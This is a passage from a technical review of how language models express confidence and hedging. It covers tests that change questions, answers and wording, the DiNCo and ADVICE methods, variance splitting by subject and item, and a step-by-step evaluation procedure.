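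Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeek-R1-8B was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, but it sounded more decisive than Qwen3-8B, another reasoning model built on the same base. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1-8B's faithfulness, measured with DeepConf, was 0.79, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. So any gain depends on the particular reasoning training.

Prompts did little to change the style. The metacognitive prompts that had made ordinary answers more faithful barely changed the average faithfulness of traces. The strongest of these prompts changed QwQ-32B's decisiveness by less than 0.02 on every dataset. The same prompt raised DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 63% to 77% but changed its faithfulness by less than 0.01 on each estimate.

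### Why hedges can rank answers without matching confidence

Pandey and colleagues found that hedges help to identify wrong answers, and Gani and colleagues found that hedges are often a poor match for confidence. Both findings can be true, because ranking answers by their hedges doesn't depend on how much the model hedges overall.

A hypothetical model assigns 95% confidence to half its answers and 65% to the rest, and is right at those rates. The table shows three ways it might express doubt in its traces.

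| Decisiveness when 95% sure | Decisiveness when 65% sure | Average faithfulness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that always sounds hesitant, at 0.55 and 0.45, ranks its answers as well as the decisive one, but its faithfulness is the lowest of the three, below even the model that stays at 0.80. Training that made every trace more hesitant would lower faithfulness without affecting the ranking. The studies used different models and questions, so this shows only that their results are compatible.

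The overall amount of hedging is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a model is. Ten hedges might be few for Qwen3 and many for GPT-OSS, and a new round of training could change what is normal for either. Similar levels of hedging can also accompany very different accuracy on different subjects. DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces had an average decisiveness of 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it was right 6% of the time, and 0.67 on legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time. Its hedges are useful to a reader only when compared with its usual hedging on similar questions, in traces of similar length.

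## Checks that change the question, the answer or the wording

Length, difficulty and subject can make formulaic doubt look informative because they tend to vary with the chance of an error. An investigator can separate their effects by changing one thing at a time and keeping the rest fixed.

| What the investigator changes | If the expression is formulaic | If it is content-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
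| Hard items replace easy ones on the same subject | No change | Confidence falls |
| A wrong answer replaces a right one | No change | Confidence falls, if it depends on the answer |
| "How likely is this to be right?" becomes "How likely is this to be wrong?" | The same pair of numbers for every item | Pairs that add up to 100% and differ between items |
| A paraphrase replaces the request for confidence | No change, or a similar shift for every item | Little change |
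| The prompt gains praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark | No change, or a similar shift for every item | Little change |

A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer is stable under paraphrase and praise, so those checks alone would rate the most formulaic model highest. Stability counts in a model's favour only if one of the first two checks has shown that its confidence can change for a good reason.

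### Easy and hard questions on one subject

Suppose an investigator asks a model several times for the release year of each of 200 films, always in the same words. For 100 of the films the model gives the same year every time, and for the other 100 its answers vary. If its expressions of confidence are formulaic, average stated confidence should be about the same for both groups. If stated confidence has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.4 points, so an average 5 points lower for the films with varying answers would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

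The model might lower its confidence only for unfamiliar titles. That would still be content-sensitive, but it would mislead readers about famous films that the model misdates. To separate familiarity from uncertainty, the investigator can include some famous films that the model dates inconsistently and some obscure ones that it always dates the same way. Choosing hard films by whether other models get them wrong, as in Bao and colleagues' measure of difficulty, tests whether confidence follows general difficulty, which may differ from the model's own uncertainty.

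A model can pass this check even if its confidence does not depend on its answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each and difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1. One confidence score was the chance of answering the question correctly, regardless of the answer given. It had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it was the same for right and wrong answers to the same question. Confidence like this would help a reader decide which questions to check, but not which of two answers to the same question to believe.

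### Replacing the answer

An investigator can test whether confidence depends on the answer by keeping the question the same and changing the answer that the model rates. Xia and colleagues turned this into a measure that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It takes the gap in confidence between a model's most common and least common answers to a question, then subtracts the typical gap between paraphrases of the most common answer. Most of the ten confidence estimation methods they tested gave similar scores to paraphrases but struggled to distinguish answers with different meanings. Random confidence scores also produce a result above zero on this measure (0.18 in the simulation), so investigators need to check separately that paraphrases get similar scores.

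Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, argue that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer, and that this is a main cause of overconfidence. They showed each of two models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible confidence rating. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69. Most values were close to 0, with a long tail of larger ones.

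Even an ideal model would produce many of those small values. On a four-option question, three of the six possible pairs consist of two wrong answers, and a model that could identify the right answer would give both wrong ones the same low confidence. Comparing only right answers with wrong ones would avoid this problem.

In a second test, which is harder to explain away, Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with an equal number of filler tokens, and the models whose results they show still reported high confidence. However, filler is an unusual input, and the result may not hold for every model. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's activations in the larger Gemma 3 27B with averages, the model's confidence fell to the lowest category.

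As a remedy, *ADVICE* trains a model on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The training penalises similar confidence distributions for the two answers and higher confidence in the wrong one. Training on about 1,000 to 2,000 trivia questions raised AUROC from 0.52–0.56 to 0.75–0.77 on trivia in three models, and from 0.50–0.52 to 0.63–0.69 on general knowledge (MMLU). After training, confidence fell sharply when filler replaced the answer.

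Greater dependence on the answer went with better discrimination, but the training also taught the models which answers were right, so the result can't show that the greater dependence caused the improvement. ConfTuner, which trains for accurate confidence in each answer separately, did better than *ADVICE* on Gemma 2, with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia compared with 0.77.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, treat a confidence score as the product of a protocol, which consists of the prompt, the answer the model rates, and how the researcher reads the score. They tested five open models, each with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. In one test, they wrote an answer where the model's own guess would normally go and let the model add only the probability that this answer was right.

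On average, the models gave the right answer 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. They gave it more confidence in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, the right answer scored higher 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the supplied answer belonged to a different question, average confidence was only 18%. Confidence therefore did depend on the answer, but it seems to have depended much more on whether the answer was the right kind of thing than on whether it was true. The two kinds of wrong answer aren't quite comparable, because Kim and Kang used answers from different questions only when no other model had answered the original question wrongly, and those questions were probably easier.

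When a model had answered a question wrongly, it assigned about as much confidence to its own wrong answer as to the right one, and 4.4 points more than to another model's wrong answer. This result matters more to users than the overall average because the mistakes they see are the model's own.

The way an answer was written affected the models' confidence more than whether it was correct. Trivia questions often have several accepted answers, and the models gave the dataset's main form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative on its list, though both were correct. The main form was also much closer to how the models usually answer. Supplied answers should be written in the model's usual style, because if an investigator replaces "Muhammad Ali" with "Frazier, Joseph William", a fall in confidence may come from the style of the name.

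Who appears to have written an answer also affects how much confidence a model expresses in it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models the same multiple-choice answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, stated percentages were 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and ratings in words were 27 points higher on a 100-point scale. The gap in percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

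So if an investigator compares a model's own answer with a wrong one typed by the user, confidence may fall by 18 points even if it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Both answers should appear in the same place, as they did in Kim and Kang's test.

Replacing the answer makes sense only as a test of confidence that a model states after answering, so a model that states confidence only beforehand can't fail it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated beforehand estimates the chance of solving the question, while confidence stated afterwards estimates the chance that a particular answer is right.

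### Adding up confidence in rival answers

A person can't have been born in both 1980 and 1990, so a model's confidence in the two years shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this to correct overconfidence. Their method, DiNCo, has the model produce rival answers, or distractors, and rate each one in a separate request. It then divides the confidence in the original answer, $f(c_0)$, by the total:

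$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c}w_c\,f(c)\bigr)}.$$

The weight $w_c$ is small for a rival that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer. If a model gave 90% to each of five different birth years, the total would be 4.5, and its confidence in the first year would fall to 20%.

In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B rated ten candidate answers per question. Its confidence in each answer was the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether that answer was correct. The ten probabilities often added up to more than 1, and their total was higher on average for questions that the model had answered wrongly. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that when the model has little information about a subject, simply including a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. If they are right, the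 excess confidence does depend on the question, but it is largest on the questions where confidence should be lowest.

DiNCo reduced calibration error by 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on the harder SimpleQA, compared with the best alternative. These gains don't show that the original confidence reports contained much information. If a model gives the same confidence $c$ to every answer and the total is above 1, the formula becomes

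$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{c}{c+c\sum w_c}=\frac{1}{1+\sum w_c}.$$

The corrected score then depends only on how many distinct rivals the model produced, not on $c$. DiNCo also averages this score with agreement among repeated answers, which is a separate source of information. The uncorrected total is more useful as a test for formulaic confidence, but it can also miss a formula. For example, a model that gave 10% to each of five rivals would have a total of only 0.5.

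### Reversing the question

The balanced scales that survey researchers use to separate opinion from agreement have a direct equivalent here. Let $p$ be the stated probability that an answer is right and $q$ the stated probability, in a separate request, that the same answer is wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the earlier formulas give the model's judgment, $o$, and its habit of giving high numbers, $s$:

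$$o=\frac{p-q}{2},\qquad s=\frac{p+q-1}{2}.$$

A model that replies 90% to both questions scores 0 for judgment and 0.4 for habit, while one that replies 90% and 10% scores 0.4 for judgment and 0 for habit. But a model could reply 90% and 10% about every answer it gives, which would be consistent and entirely formulaic. The investigator therefore has to check whether $o$ varies between items.

Some recent models handle the reversal fairly well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to rate their own answers to 99 trivia questions, then repeated the request in reverse and in a paraphrase.

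| | Average change | Answers that crossed an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, reversed | 4.3 points | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek Flash, paraphrased | 8.4 points | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reversed | 6.6 points | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, paraphrased | 5.3 points | 4.0% |

Reversing the question changed DeepSeek's ratings less than simply paraphrasing it did, so neither model strongly tends to give a high number whichever way the question is asked. Some of the changes in Sonnet's ratings may be due to chance, because its ratings involved random sampling and the study reports no repeats of the identical request.

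Their ratings didn't follow a fixed formula either. The confidence the two models stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, far above most figures for smaller models. But the two models made only nine and eight errors. Each of eight errors contributes an eighth of the AUROC, so a single confident mistake could lower it by up to 0.125.

Scoring answers can be a larger problem than the wording. The scoring program originally marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong. Four were right answers that it failed to recognise, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell", and a fifth came from a question with a disputed answer. For Sonnet, four of 12 apparent errors disappeared in the same way. A confident right answer marked wrong looks just like formulaic overconfidence, and a few of these can determine the result for an accurate model.

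### Li's checks from survey research

In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) took several such checks from survey research and applied them to labels instead of confidence. He had three sizes of Llama 3.1 classify 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution: an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. One check reassigned the letters A, B and C to different options, another reordered the options but kept each one's letter, and the third asked what was *not* the main contribution.

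These changes altered about 5–25% of the labels. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, changed 10.5–25.4% of its labels, depending on the check. The largest, with 405 billion, changed more than 5% on average. Li also found that accuracy could hide this instability, because in the rare categories about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable by these checks.

These effects can change a study's conclusions. Li used the labels to test whether technical advances get fewer citations than new findings. The 70-billion-parameter model's original labels showed a clear difference, but it almost vanished when Li used the model's labels from the reversed question.

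Stable labels aren't necessarily good ones. New findings made up 79% of the papers, so a model that always chose "new finding" would be 79% accurate and would never change its label when the options were reordered. A strong preference for the most common label may also explain why, among papers with an interesting hypothesis, the labels that changed were often more accurate than those that stayed the same.

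Li's checks can still help test stated confidence. If a model's answer changes when the options change position, the model is evidently unsure of it, and its stated confidence, if content-sensitive, should be lower than on items where the answer stays the same. An investigator can make this comparison without the right answers or token probabilities.

### Wording and the measure of intrinsic confidence

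Changing a prompt's wording also affects the token probabilities that researchers use to judge stated confidence. In their main experiment, Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. That probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

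The order of the answers also changed. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70, so which measure looked better depended on the prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the better measure switched by more than chance could explain. Most of the difference came from the instruction to reply with only a short guess.

Whether a model's stated and internal confidence disagree may thus depend on the prompt the researcher used to measure internal confidence. Kim and Kang recommend publishing the full prompt and, when a model rates its own answers, measuring token probability under the prompt that produced those answers.

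### Praise, criticism and follow-up questions

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks contain no information about whether an answer is right. If such remarks raised stated confidence by five points on every answer, the ranking of answers would stay the same, but more wrong answers would pass a fixed threshold. The remarks that Zhang and colleagues tested did more harm than that, because they also weakened the relation between stated confidence and internal probability. Telling models to base their stated confidence on their final-layer probabilities did not significantly improve that relation.

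Criticism in real conversations often contains information. Tran separated what a user does (asking again, agreeing or objecting) from any alternative answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 wrong answers to trivia questions when asked again. Continuing to ask corrected only two of them, while stating the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the phrasing. A model that becomes less confident after "I think it was Joe Frazier" may be responding to the name, which would be reasonable.

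The test should therefore use an empty objection, such as "I think that's wrong", and ask the model to rate its original answer. Tran found that empty objections made answers unstable, so a model that isn't told which answer to rate might rate a new one. The comparison also needs a neutral remark at the same point in the conversation, because Qwen's confidence fell as the number of turns increased.

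### Splitting the variation in hedging

The earlier example of the medical disclaimer raised the possibility that a model hedges by subject. To measure how far it does, an investigator can divide the variation in its hedging into three parts. Let $y_{sik}$ be the decisiveness of the model's $k$-th answer to item $i$ in subject $s$:

$$y_{sik}=\mu+a_s+b_{si}+e_{sik}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is the effect of the subject, $b_{si}$ is the effect of the item within its subject, and $e_{sik}$ is the variation between answers to the same item due to question wording or random sampling.

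Suppose the variance is 0.030 between subjects, 0.002 between items on the same subject, and 0.008 from wording and sampling. The total is 0.040, so subject accounts for 75% of the variation, item for 5%, and wording and sampling for 20%. This model hedges by topic, since the standard deviation on the scale from 0 to 1 is 0.17 between subjects but only 0.045 between items on the same subject.

The calculation uses variance components analysis, a standard statistical technique. It isn't a published benchmark, and there is no agreed item share above which hedging counts as content-sensitive.

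Separating item variance from noise requires repeated answers. With one answer per item, noise looks like a difference between items, and the apparent item variance is 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.010, which is 25% of the total and five times the true share. With ten answers per item, the item averages within a subject have a variance of 0.002 + 0.008/10 = 0.0028, and the investigator can estimate the remaining noise from the repeats and subtract it.

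The number of subjects limits how precisely the subject share can be estimated. If there are ten subjects and their effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the subject variance runs from about 0.014 to 0.100. The subject share could therefore be from 59% to 91%, which still supports the conclusion that this model hedges by topic.

A small item share isn't a fault if the model's confidence is the same for every item in a subject, because its hedging shouldn't vary there either. The investigator should therefore apply the same split to a measure of intrinsic confidence, such as agreement among repeated answers. If agreement varies widely within subjects but hedging doesn't, the hedging fails to reflect differences in the model's confidence.

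A large item share isn't always good either, because the hedges may depend on the length of the question or how famous a name in it is. Some of the variation counted as noise may also be meaningful. If the model gives two different answers to the same question and hedges only one, the hedge may depend on the answer.

### An ordered procedure for one model

The following order puts cheap checks that can end the investigation before expensive ones. The sample sizes are rough guides.

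1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the exact request for confidence, and choose any thresholds before looking at results. For numerical confidence, ask in a separate request after the answer, as Kumaran did, so that later steps can reuse the same answer. For hedges, score the ordinary answers.
2. **Choose 400 questions**, 40 in each of ten subjects, that the model gets right about 65% of the time in each subject. This gives about 14 errors per subject and 140 overall. A very accurate model needs harder questions. Check by hand every answer that the scoring program marks as wrong and a sample of those it marks as right.
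3. **Collect ten answers to each question**, using five wordings twice each, and the stated confidence or hedging in each answer. This makes 4,000 answers, which also provide the measure of agreement. Record missing confidence reports as missing.
4. **Count the values and apply the validity screen.** If nearly all the reports are the same, try one other scale. If they still don't vary, stop.
5. **Split the variation** in stated doubt and in agreement into subject, item and noise.
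6. **Compare right and wrong answers within each subject**, using one answer per question, and average the ten AUROCs. With 14 errors and 26 right answers per subject, chance alone would usually put this average between 0.44 and 0.56. Repeat the comparison among answers of similar length, and do the same with consistent and inconsistent items in place of right and wrong answers.
7. **Replace the answer on 200 questions** with the right answer and with a plausible wrong one, both in the model's usual style and in the same position. If the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, their average has a standard error of about 2 points, enough to detect a gap as small as the one that Kim and Kang found. Include 50 answers that belong to other questions, to check that the model's confidence can fall at all.
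8. **Reverse the question, paraphrase it and add empty remarks** on the same 200 questions, keeping the answers fixed. Compare each change in confidence with the change between two identical requests.
9. **Repeat steps 5 and 6 on new subjects** if the results will guide how people use the model.

Step 7 applies only to confidence that the model states on request. Hedges are part of the answer, so replacing the answer would remove them.

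| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The reports barely vary on either scale | The expression is formulaic on the scales tested |
| The subject share is large and the item share small, while agreement varies within subjects | The model hedges by topic, and its doubt can't show which answers on a subject to check |
| The item share is clear, but the AUROC within subjects is close to 0.5 | The expression follows something about the question that doesn't predict errors, such as its length |
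| The AUROC within subjects is above chance, but replacing the answer changes little | The expression follows the difficulty of the question and can show which questions to check |
| Right answers also get clearly more confidence than plausible wrong ones | The expression depends on the answer as well as the question |
| The reports predict which answers the model withholds, but not which of the others are right | The expression follows the readiness to commit |
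| Paraphrases or empty remarks change the reports more than identical repeats do | Any of the conclusions above holds only for the prompt tested |

A good result in this procedure supports using the reports to rank answers, but not treating them as probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give similar advice for scores that vary and correlate with correctness on new questions. A model whose "90%" answers are right 70% of the time and whose "80%" answers are right 40% of the time would pass most of these checks, but its users would still need to know the real rates.
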